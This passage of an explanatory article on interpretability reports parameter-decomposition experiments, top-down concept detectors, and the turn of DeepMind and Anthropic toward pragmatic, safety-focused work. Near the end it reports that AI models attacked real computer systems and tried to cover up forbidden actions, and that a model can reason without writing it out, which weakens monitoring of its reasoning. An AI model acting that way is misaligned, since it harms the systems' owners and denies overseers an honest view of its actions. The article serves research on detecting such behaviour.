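| What was running | Loss | Share of original training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary ones, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
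| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

So using only the necessary subcomponents makes the model about as good as it was an eighth of the way through training. That is a large loss, although it comes from decomposing nearly the whole model at once. Gao and colleagues reported a figure of 10% for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, but the two models are so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

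The decomposition also fails under a search for harmful combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents to weaken. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, so weakening these subcomponents could severely change the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect resistance to such a search is desirable, because it can add up tiny effects that no explanation needs to include. They do want more resistance than the decomposition has, but they don't know how much would be enough.

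VPD reconstructed the model's predictions better than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. Much of that lead came from the training goal, since VPD is trained on the final output and transcoders are usually trained on one layer at a time. When the researchers trained the methods for matching goals, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, though its performance held up better than the transcoders' when the test differed from the training goal.

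VPD has the clear advantage of working on attention as well as on MLPs. Studies of attention usually examine one head at a time, but in this model a single pair of subcomponents, spread across the heads of one layer, directed attention to recent tokens. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced that attention, while removing most other subcomponents barely changed it. Studying neurons can't reveal this, because attention layers have no neurons like those in MLPs.

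The researchers also traced how the model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v". They found a set of 14 subcomponents that could predict the bracket with everything else switched off, but it failed completely when other subcomponents were switched back on at harmful strengths. A set that held up better in this test had 158 subcomponents. A small circuit that gives the right answer can therefore leave out most of the computation. The same caution applies to circuits made of neurons or dictionary features.

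Finally, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model by hand. They found a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its write direction to the one for the letter "o", so that the model would produce surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere. Ordinary further training on 947 examples did better. Training on only ten examples caused fewer side effects than the edit did in nearby text, but more in text generally. They say they picked this example because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

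People had little influence on what the subcomponents were, beyond setting the method's goals and penalties. But they still needed descriptions to find the emoticon subcomponent and to understand the bracket circuit. A language model wrote the labels, and it missed that two subcomponents respond mainly to a position near the start of the text. When a language model had to pick the odd passage out, subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the researchers ignored low values of g. On this evidence, VPD improves the units more than their descriptions.

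### Choosing the level by the task

Some researchers start with a concept or behaviour that matters to them and, without tracing every underlying process, look for a pattern in the network that tracks it, whatever the pattern consists of. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended this kind of approach when they criticised attempts to explain networks from the bottom up.

*Aggregate and conquer* (2025) uses a nonlinear predictor at each layer to find the directions that best indicate a chosen concept, then combines the layers into one detector. The same directions can steer the model. The method works without anyone first deciding whether the concept has its own neuron or dictionary feature, and it can detect a concept whose signal is spread thinly over several layers.

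The drawback of top-down methods is that people must again choose the concept before they start, as they did with "has stripes" and "lives in water". The detector finds only the concept they chose, and it can confuse that concept with whatever usually accompanies it, as the attribute detectors did with "furry" and "brown". The old question therefore applies most directly to top-down methods, although they have more information to work with than the old detectors did.

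The J-lens is a compromise between the two approaches. Nobody lists the concepts in advance, but its readings are words from the model's vocabulary, which makes them easy to read but limits what they can express. According to its inventors, a model does a much larger amount of automatic processing beneath the concepts it is ready to put into words. The J-lens might have no word to return for a counter of the kind Smith imagined, which matches nothing in the text.

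In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. It turned to what it called pragmatic interpretability, choosing problems on which it could measure progress and trying simple methods first. Its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders earlier that year had also supported this change.

A year later Anthropic's team described a similar move. Its long-term programme had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within about six to 18 months. It wants to catch unwanted behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, and to find the causes of incidents that have already happened.

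Lindsey gives mostly practical reasons to stop waiting for a complete decomposition, and they would apply even if one were possible. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less in future. Claude and other AIs have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

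A rough tool can be enough for investigating an incident afterward, because the investigators can check each lead against the transcript. A monitor that flags deception needs to be more reliable, and it relies on a named element just as a filter built on a dictionary feature does.
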